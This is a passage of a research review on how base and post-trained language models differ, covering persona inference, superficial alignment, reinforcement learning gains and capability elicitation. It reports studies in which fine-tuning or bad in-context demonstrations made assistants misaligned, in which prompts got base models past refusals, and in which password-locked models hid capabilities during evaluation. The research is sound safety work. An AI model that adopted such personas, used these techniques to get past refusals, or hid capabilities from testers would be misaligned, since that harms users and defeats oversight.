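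$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')},$$

where $c$ is the personality, $c'$ is any behaviour that doesn't fit it and $x$ is the prompt. Unlike in the toy case, the evidence has to grow more slowly than the number of examples. With that adjustment, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data that the researchers had held back. Answering yes or no is a thin slice of a character, but it makes the shift easy to measure.

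Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model learned the concept in pretraining. For the error to be as low as possible, the examples must distinguish the concept from its rivals by more than the confusion that the prompt's format introduces. (A biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt made of separate examples does.) A speaker that closely resembles a much more common one is therefore hard to select, and one with no counterpart in the training text may be impossible to select.

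Large language models may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. The proof covers text from a simple artificial process, and Xie and colleagues confirmed its result by training small models on synthetic documents. This shows that in-context learning can arise from inference about concepts, but not that it does in GPT-3. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistics, reports other researchers' evidence against the claim that language models follow Bayes' rule. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's prediction should not drift on average when it receives further examples drawn from its own predictions. Those researchers found that language models' predictions do drift.

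The symmetry argument can hold despite that objection, because it depends only on the rougher claim that examples of one kind make more text of that kind likely. Zhao and colleagues showed this for base models in experiments where mismatched answers in the demonstrations led to more mismatched answers in the output.

### Models as simulators of characters

When the hidden concept is a speaker, this account is close to the more general view of language models in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and a goal-seeking animal but do not include the animal's goals. It therefore distinguishes the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and events in the text the model generates. Its "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictive model can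 simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

That claim is about predictors in general, but a particular model can draw only on its training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a version that is easier to test, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference. David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model needs some representation of a person who acts selfishly and hides it. Filtering for toxic language would not remove characters like David from the training text.

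Lu and colleagues found a direction in assistant models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful and professional kinds of people. This supports the idea that prompting and post-training both draw on characters the model learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning experiments provide more evidence. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it would then praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after such fine-tuning and found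 several patterns that correspond to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, that pattern is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Training on insecure code seems to have made the model more likely to speak as a type of person it could already portray.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models without safety training, so losing safety training can't fully explain it. These experiments are good evidence that unpleasant characters are present after pretraining, but they changed the weights, so they are weaker evidence that a prompt alone can elicit those characters. *Conditional misalignment* comes closer to showing this. After some common remedies for emergent misalignment, models passed the usual tests but behaved badly again when the test questions contained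 cues from the original training. In those models, the context determined which character appeared while the weights stayed the same.

### Steering towards people's values and opinions

Most uses of this flexibility are harmless. Someone might want a draft in their own style, or a simulation of how people in different countries would answer a survey. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 90 such tasks from over 40 data sources. In one, the prompt contains up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and the model has to predict the next answer. The model can't work out what this person thinks about religion or work from general knowledge alone, so it has to use the earlier answers.

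Sorensen and colleagues ran the tasks on base and assistant versions of three models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B). Across 76 comparisons of accuracy, the assistant version was significantly worse in 35 and significantly better in only 7. On eight ordinary capability tests using the same method, the assistant versions did as well or better in 21 of 24 comparisons. Post-training apparently left the models able to use examples as reminders of a familiar task, but made it harder for examples to move them towards an unfamiliar person. They suggest that post-training may give models very strong default expectations, equivalent to starting at odds of 1,000 to 1 in the two-speaker example.

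The differences in accuracy are often small. On the World Values Survey, the Gemma base model predicted 42.1% of answers correctly and the assistant version 40.4%. The difference in loss, which penalises a model for being confident and wrong, was much larger (1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the assistant version). The assistant version's best guess was nearly as good, but it gave far too little probability to other answers. Even the base model predicted most answers incorrectly, so it was far from imitating anyone faithfully.

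This is the clearest support for the symmetry argument that involves actual base models and harmless targets, but it does not show whether some directions are harder to steer toward than others. Testing that requires steering the same trait both ways, as *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) does with opposed sets of statements. For agreeableness, one set includes a statement that kindness and respect are important, and the other includes one about enjoying confrontations. There is no reason to expect a base model to respond equally in both directions, because developers filter some kinds of text out of pretraining and add others, including assistant transcripts and, in some experiments, stories about well-behaved AI. Each of these choices changes how likely the model is to show a trait before any prompting.

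### Bad examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment can also happen without fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported that putting bad examples on a narrow subject in the prompt could make a model answer badly on unrelated subjects. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then investigated which feature of such prompts is responsible.

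The prompts contained sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version presented these answers as demonstrations of how the assistant replies, while the other presented the same words as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, 35 of which had nothing to do with money, physical danger, health or crime. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply was coherent and whether it was misaligned. The table gives the percentage of replies that were both, and includes some results for a third set of examples that stated false beliefs.

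| Assistant model | Subject of the examples | As demonstrations | As documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

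Gemini's rates with demonstrations were still 28.6% and 31.4% on the 35 unrelated questions. Its reply to a question about feeling isolated after a move abroad recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the prompt presented the same bad advice as excerpts, the reply suggested learning some basic phrases of the language. Human raters who didn't know which prompt produced each reply found nearly the same gap.

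Harmful text therefore produced misaligned replies only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. Formatting the text as question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as negative examples. An explicit request to continue in the same manner raised the rate of misaligned replies to 54.3% on the unrelated questions, but the same request produced none when the prompt contained safe advice of matching length. A system message marking the material as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned replies to zero in attacks that otherwise succeeded 40% to 56% of the time.

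The hidden-concept account predicts much of this, because bad advice quoted in a document is evidence about whoever gave it, while a demonstration is evidence about the next speaker. Liu and colleagues point out that plain instruction-following would predict the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model is inferring a character.

Gemini's rate with financial examples fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as it refused more often. This also fits the simple Bayesian picture badly, because more examples should push a model further in the same direction. The test used only one set of examples, so the cause could be their content or the length of the prompt. A long run of reckless advice may also be evidence that a safety-trained assistant should decline.

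All the models in these experiments were assistants, so how a base model would behave can only be inferred. Liu and colleagues also tried open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models, but found no consistent effect even with 128 examples, because most refused or became incoherent. A base model has no safety training to counter the pattern, and Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that examples change its behavior more easily. But it may just continue the list without becoming reckless on new subjects.

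Form matters in fine-tuning too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on synthetic instructions and responses derived from misaligned human-written text reliably caused emergent misalignment, but training on the text itself did not. In both cases, bad material affected the assistant's character mainly when it was presented as something the assistant had said.

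### Base models that refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, which one might not expect if pretraining only taught them to continue text. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The refusals were selective, since both base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary.

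Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may well have included chatbot refusals. Several commenters argued that these were hardly pure base models. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its data for safety, and the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instruction data. LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, which is harder to explain because its training data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often said that it did not understand or did not know how to help. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals", and one commenter suggested that such replies are very common on the internet.

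A further check in the comments used Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. With a bare template that labelled the two sides "User" and "Assistant", the model refused 13% of the harmful requests. With an opening sentence that described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant but did not mention harm or refusing, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were again incompetent.

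So these refusals count against the strong version of the symmetry argument. Once a document says that an assistant is speaking, a base model leans towards declining harmful requests, and a prompt meant to elicit compliance has to overcome that tendency. But the refusals also illustrate the mechanism behind the argument, because changing only the description of the speaker raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100%. A developer can't rely on refusals that depend so heavily on text the user writes.

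Post-training may partly strengthen a tendency to refuse that base models already have. When Kissane and colleagues added a "refusal direction" to the base models' internal activity, the models refused over 88% of the harmful requests. For Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a direction taken from the chat model worked in the base model too. LLaMA 1 fit this pattern less well, and chat training seems to have changed more of the mechanism there. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also notes that base models refuse some harmful instructions and that researchers can extract a refusal direction from them.

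*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a prompt can overcome this leaning. It found that prompted base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could answer harmful requests about as well as models fine-tuned for the purpose, as judged by GPT-4.

### Willingness and competence

A judge of this sort can tell whether an answer is relevant, clear and detailed, but it is much less reliable on whether the answer would work in practice. That matters because changing the speaker does not add knowledge to the weights. A prompt can make a base model write with a chess grandmaster's confidence and vocabulary, but the moves will be only as good as the model's own chess. The prediction orthogonality thesis includes this limit. Marks and colleagues make the same point with a character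 who says that water boils at 50°C, possibly because the character's author doesn't know any better.

Most of the experiments on bad behaviour measure willingness. Telling a lonely person to abandon their friends, or agreeing with a narcissistic statement, takes no expertise. Gemini's 30% therefore shows how far examples can shift a model's dispositions, but provides almost no evidence about what the model could help somebody do.

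A prompt can also make a model write as someone less capable than it is. For example, a faithful continuation of a beginner's homework contains a beginner's mistakes. Someone who evaluates models for dangerous capabilities commented on Kissane and colleagues' post that when prompting gets past a refusal, the answer is usually weaker than one from a fine-tuned model. The commenter gives no data, but if they are right, tests that rely on prompts will underestimate what the weights can do.

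The distinction matters more for some tasks than others. Giving bad advice of a kind common on the web requires only a willing speaker. A long project also requires skill at agent tasks, and base models had mixed results on these in Qin and colleagues' tests.

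## What post-training adds to a base model

If a short prompt can turn a base model into a passable assistant, post-training may add less than its cost suggests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated this as a definite claim seven months before URIAL. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

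### The LIMA experiment

If alignment is mostly about format, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

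Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% of the time, and DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In another test, training a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not improve the ratings ChatGPT gave its answers.

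LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model went wrong within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

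These are good results for 1,000 examples, but GPT-4 still won outright in 57% of comparisons, and the prompts were mostly requests for advice, explanations and stories. With only 13 training examples that partly or fully declined a request, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that showed malicious intent.

The hypothesis also runs together three claims:

- Post-training adds no knowledge.
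- Post-training adds no capability.
- Post-training changes only style.

Post-training can change a model's knowledge, style or capabilities without changing all three. For example, fine-tuning a model to check its sums before answering would teach it no new facts, but more of its answers would be right, so the change would go beyond style. Whether the model had gained a capability would depend on whether it could already check its sums under a suitable prompt. Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's new telephone directory, by contrast, would add knowledge and leave the style alone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds that both sides of the debate have relied on undefined terms, and restates the hypothesis in terms of program length.

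### Comparing the models token by token

LIMA's evidence is indirect, since it shows only that a small amount of training is enough. Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence by comparing base models with their assistant versions one token at a time:

1. Give a question to the assistant model and let it write an answer, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the assistant has written so far.
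3. Find where the assistant's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.
4. Count the position as unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the assistant's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to warnings and refusals. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

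This is strong evidence that the facts in such answers come from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the two models are nearly the same, because in the second step the base model predicts each token from the assistant's preceding text, never from its own. That text already reflects how the assistant began, what it covered and in what order, so the base model only has to match the next token. If it generated the whole answer itself, its text would soon diverge from the assistant's. If the disagreements were spread evenly, a base model that always chose its own top token would reproduce the assistant's first ten tokens only about 8% of the time ($0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$). The real rate should be lower, because the disagreements cluster at the start.

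The percentages also weight every token equally. Suppose an assistant declines a request in 100 tokens beginning "I cannot", where the base model would have begun "Here is". After "I cannot", the base model would probably predict most of the remaining tokens too, because reasons for declining naturally follow. The comparison might then show only one or two shifted tokens, even though the answer does the opposite of what the base model would have done. Refusals can be fragile partly because they depend on these opening tokens.

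A single token can matter just as much in arithmetic. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a customer spends \$204, \$160 and \$330 at a bakery. Llama 2's chat version correctly gives the total as \$694. Even when given the chat version's working, the base model gives 8 a higher probability than 6 as the first digit, which would make the total \$894. This one-token difference makes the answer wrong and has nothing to do with style.

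The pattern changes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and smaller models not trained to reason this way. Disagreement fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Most disagreements came at the start of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, the same size as the smaller models, agreed closely with the large one throughout, which suggests that size was not the cause.

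Words like "wait" can lead a model to recheck its work, even though they seem to be only a matter of style. Li and colleagues had a large model write the opening of sentences and a weaker model finish them once the two agreed. This kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance, depending on the test and settings. A change in phrasing can therefore improve the reasoning that follows, which makes it hard to separate the claim about style from the claim about capability.

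### Retraining only the last layer

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. The last step in a language model multiplies its final internal state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible next token. They left the rest of the base model fixed and trained a correction to this matrix,

$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h_t,$$

so that the base model's predictions would match those of the assistant version as closely as possible. The correction can make "To find" a likelier opening than a heading, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the question. The table compares this with other ways of adapting Llama 2. The maths figures are percentages of correct answers to school-level problems, and a lower harm score means safer answers to harmful requests.

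| Llama 2 version | Maths, 7B | Maths, 13B | Harm score, 7B | Harm score, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.84 | 4.34 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9 | 17.7 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 11.4 | 4.63 | 4.61 |
| Base model with a new last layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0 | 32.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new last layer matched the chat version on safety and recovered an average of 58% of its gain in maths. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rest of that gain depends on better reasoning and use of context. URIAL came close to the chat version on safety but improved maths much less, especially in the smaller model. LIMA's examples made the answers more harmful, presumably because nearly all the examples show an assistant doing what the user asked.

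Llama 2 was poor at mathematics, so the exact proportions may not carry over to newer models. "Superficial" here means that the correction is confined to one layer, though it can still be large. In the 7B model this matrix has about 131 million entries, enough to encode much more than a change of tone.

### Gains from more fine-tuning data

In LIMA's tests, more data made little difference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found the opposite when they chose tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

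$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.8.

They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. At 100 examples, the model's answers looked like those of a model that could do the task, but many were still wrong.

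A judge's preferences can be poor evidence of how well a model reasons. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the test problems right, and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's comparisons relied on broadly similar judgments, so they are weak evidence about reasoning, as are URIAL's ratings.

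The claim that post-training changes only style is therefore wrong. The result is weaker evidence about capability, because a model may get better at a task by using what it already has more reliably. In one of Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, the base model correctly answered 8 of 100 direct questions about news from after its pretraining data ended. A copy fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps got 32 right, although the new training data contained none of that news. The improvement probably came from better recall of scattered facts or better guessing. They also found that the fine-tuned model made better use of new facts when given them. So post-training can add knowledge, though developers mostly use it for other purposes.

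Lambert takes a view between these positions in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 Interconnects post. Lambert agrees with Zhou and colleagues that post-training mainly draws out what is already in the base model, but thinks the changes are too large to call "superficial". The post compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team improves the aerodynamics over the season, and the best teams gain more from this than from a new chassis. Similarly, the Allen Institute raised the average score of its OLMoE assistant from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pretraining unchanged.

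Lambert's best evidence is that reinforcement learning needs so few problems. Developers once fine-tuned models on up to 14 million worked mathematics examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets better results. If the skill had to come from the post-training data, we would expect the larger set to give better results. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but notes that it is hard to know whether a skill is new when pretraining covers so much text.

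### Information that does not reach the answer

Post-training can draw something out of a model only if the model contains information that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread* on six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. For comparison, Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity.

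The probes did well in every model. Given one AI text and one human text, a typical probe could tell them apart about 83% of the time for short chat messages and 97% of the time for newspaper articles, where chance is 50%. (These percentages are converted from Laubrock's $d'$.) The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some were below it. With the same prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop was enough to take a model from 50% to about 40%. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, so a probe's success doesn't prove that the model "knows" who wrote a text. But the information was available, and post-training did not help the models use it.

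Laubrock found that post-training had the opposite effect on judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could separate true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the base version of Apertus, a fully open model, rated the true statement above a matching false one only about 27% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so practically every time. The fine-tuning data for Apertus and OLMo 2 included thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none that asked who had written a text.

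To test whether the data was responsible, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts.

| Texts to judge | Ordinary conversations only | With labelled news texts |
|---|---|---|
| Other news texts from the same source | 42% | over 99% |
| Local newspaper articles | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 84% |
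| Short chat messages | 51% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on two thousand examples was enough to create what looks like a new skill at detecting AI writing, although probes showed almost no change in how the model represented the texts. The fine-tuned model made mistakes on chat messages because it applied the same pattern to them as to news, and features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chat.

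Laubrock regards these results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Swapping internal states between base and fine-tuned models showed that, from the middle layers onward, post-training had changed how the models processed the question and answer cue after the text, but not how they represented the text itself. However, the weights responsible for this change were often in early layers, where some models' representation of the text had also changed. Post-training had therefore altered more than the last step before the output, and it had a large effect on the answers in both directions.

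### What reinforcement learning adds

The view that post-training adds no capability is hardest to defend for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from supplied answers. Systems that learned to play Go this way found strategies that nobody had shown them. A language model might do the same, or it might only become more likely to use methods that the base model already used occasionally.

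#### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish these possibilities, because it rises in both cases. Researchers therefore give the model $k$ attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on any given attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Now suppose a test has two problems and training has the following effect.

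| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all. In practice, testers generate a larger number of attempts $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ would include a success:

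$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

#### The case that it adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. For mathematics, they trained base models directly, without demonstrations. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows the percentage of competition problems Qwen2.5-7B solved over the course of one training run.

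| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model's accuracy on one attempt more than quadrupled on the training problems, while the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

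Many competition answers are small whole numbers, so a base model given 256 attempts could guess some of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 school-level problems and 5 of the 6 competition problems (excluding one unclear case). They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

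Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation fine-tunes a model on long worked solutions from a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model even when both were given many attempts. The teacher can supply methods the student would almost never produce by itself, and reinforcement learning has no such source.

Yue and colleagues' runs generated only 8 attempts at each problem, which helps explain the limit. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one attempt is correct and can be reinforced. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 0.8%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model can already solve in a few attempts, and as its attempts become less varied, rarer methods may disappear.

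#### Replies and newer evidence

Yue and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion. After a short training run, models trained with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, an easier test. One was also slightly ahead on both sets of harder problems. The narrowing grew with longer training, and generating 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 reduced it somewhat. The experiments were small, with a few hundred training steps on 2,000 problems, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model past its base.

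Some later work tries to get past the limit by changing the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training with a curriculum, which orders problems usually from easy to hard, can take a model's reasoning beyond its base. This could work because a model that has become reliable at easier problems may start to solve harder ones often enough to learn from them. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" and attributes this to rare rewards, the huge number of possible outputs and the fact that models learn only from their own attempts. It credits one method, RL-PLUS, with going further by rewarding exploration and correcting for the mismatch when training data comes from outside the model.

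Agent tasks may be different, and Yue and colleagues suggested that many rounds of interaction could give a model new experience to learn from. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small set of documents. Reinforcement learning did not expand what the model could solve by reasoning alone, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On questions where each search depended on the last result, it produced a net gain of 4 in the study's count of what the model could solve, while fine-tuning on an expert's solutions with the same data produced a net loss of 4. According to the paper, the base model already put together useful sequences of searches occasionally, and training made them likely enough to count. The numbers are small, and the study used only 200 training problems.

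*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning on long documents improved a model with 4 billion weights on longer tasks. Its score rose by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 points on BrowseComp, which both test agents on finding information on the web. However, the model had only three attempts at each GAIA task, and it had already been through post-training before these 50 steps, so we can't conclude much from these gains about the limits of the base model.

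For long tasks, the distinction between a new capability and a more likely one may not mean much. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 70% of the time. The model will complete the task about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. In one sense the training added nothing, since the base model could already do each step, but nobody could have used the base model for the task. These figures exaggerate the difference because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, though training can improve that ability too.

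What post-training adds to a base model depends less on the method than on whether training brings in something the model would practically never have produced. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the common distinction between fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse, and the evidence supports them. Distillation, a kind of imitation, extended what a model could do, while reinforcement learning on single-answer problems mostly made existing solutions more likely.

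### Which capabilities a prompt can reach

A prompt works well when the model already has the information and the answer is fairly short. This covers general knowledge, explanations, everyday advice, tone, layout and polite refusals, though the refusals may last only while the prompt stays in place. A prompt can also supply missing facts if it includes the relevant document.

Prompting can get a base model to solve some harder problems if the user can run many attempts and recognise a correct one. With 256 attempts, plain Qwen2.5-7B solved about two thirds of a set of competition problems that it usually failed on the first attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests could run the model overnight and keep whatever passes, but someone asking a medical question would have no way to choose between 256 answers. That person depends on the success rate on a single attempt, which is what post-training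 improves most.

Demonstrations can also partly correct a judgment that the model gets wrong. When Laubrock put 16 labelled texts in the prompt, the models' judgments of who wrote chat messages improved reliably in 8 of 11 cases, though some models still did worse than chance. Training on 2,000 labelled examples had a much larger effect on texts similar to the training data.

Training seems most necessary for long tasks, since small improvements at each step multiply. It is also more likely than prompting to teach a base model methods that it almost never uses, especially if a stronger model can demonstrate them. Prompting is probably less limited in these ways for base models such as Olmo 3, whose midtraining already included worked reasoning.

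## Measuring how much easier the weights make a task

Publishing weights gives people whatever capabilities the weights contain, which can mean capabilities the model shows by default, only with the right prompt, or only after a little further training. Tests for these can give different results for the same model, and only some of them are useful for deciding whether to release it.

### Three meanings of "contain"

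A model's default behaviour is easy to observe but can hide what the model is capable of. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to show certain capabilities only when the prompt includes a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used similar models to test elicitation methods. Without the password, such a model can look just like one that lacks the capability, but anyone who downloads the weights also gets the capability.

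Finding a prompt that brings out a capability may not be enough to show that the model has it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that most people in machine learning count a model as able to do a task if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. They argue that this definition is too weak. For example, suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gets the sum right, but only because the answer was in the prompt.

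Harding and Sharadin would count only outputs that are best explained by the model's doing the task. To check this, a tester can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which should not. The prompt about 57 fails this test, but a prompt that listed the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers could pass. With that prompt, a model that could only look things up in a list would respond correctly to both changes, although the sums would still come from the prompt.

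The same problem arises in research on whether models have memorised their training text. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) object to counting a text as memorised whenever some prompt makes the model produce it, because the prompt could include the whole text and an instruction to repeat it. They instead require the prompt to be shorter than the text. If 8 tokens are enough to produce a 40-token quotation exactly, most of the quotation must have come from the weights. They acknowledge an exception to this rule. A short request to count from 1 to 1,000 also produces a much longer text, but nobody would say the model had memorised it.

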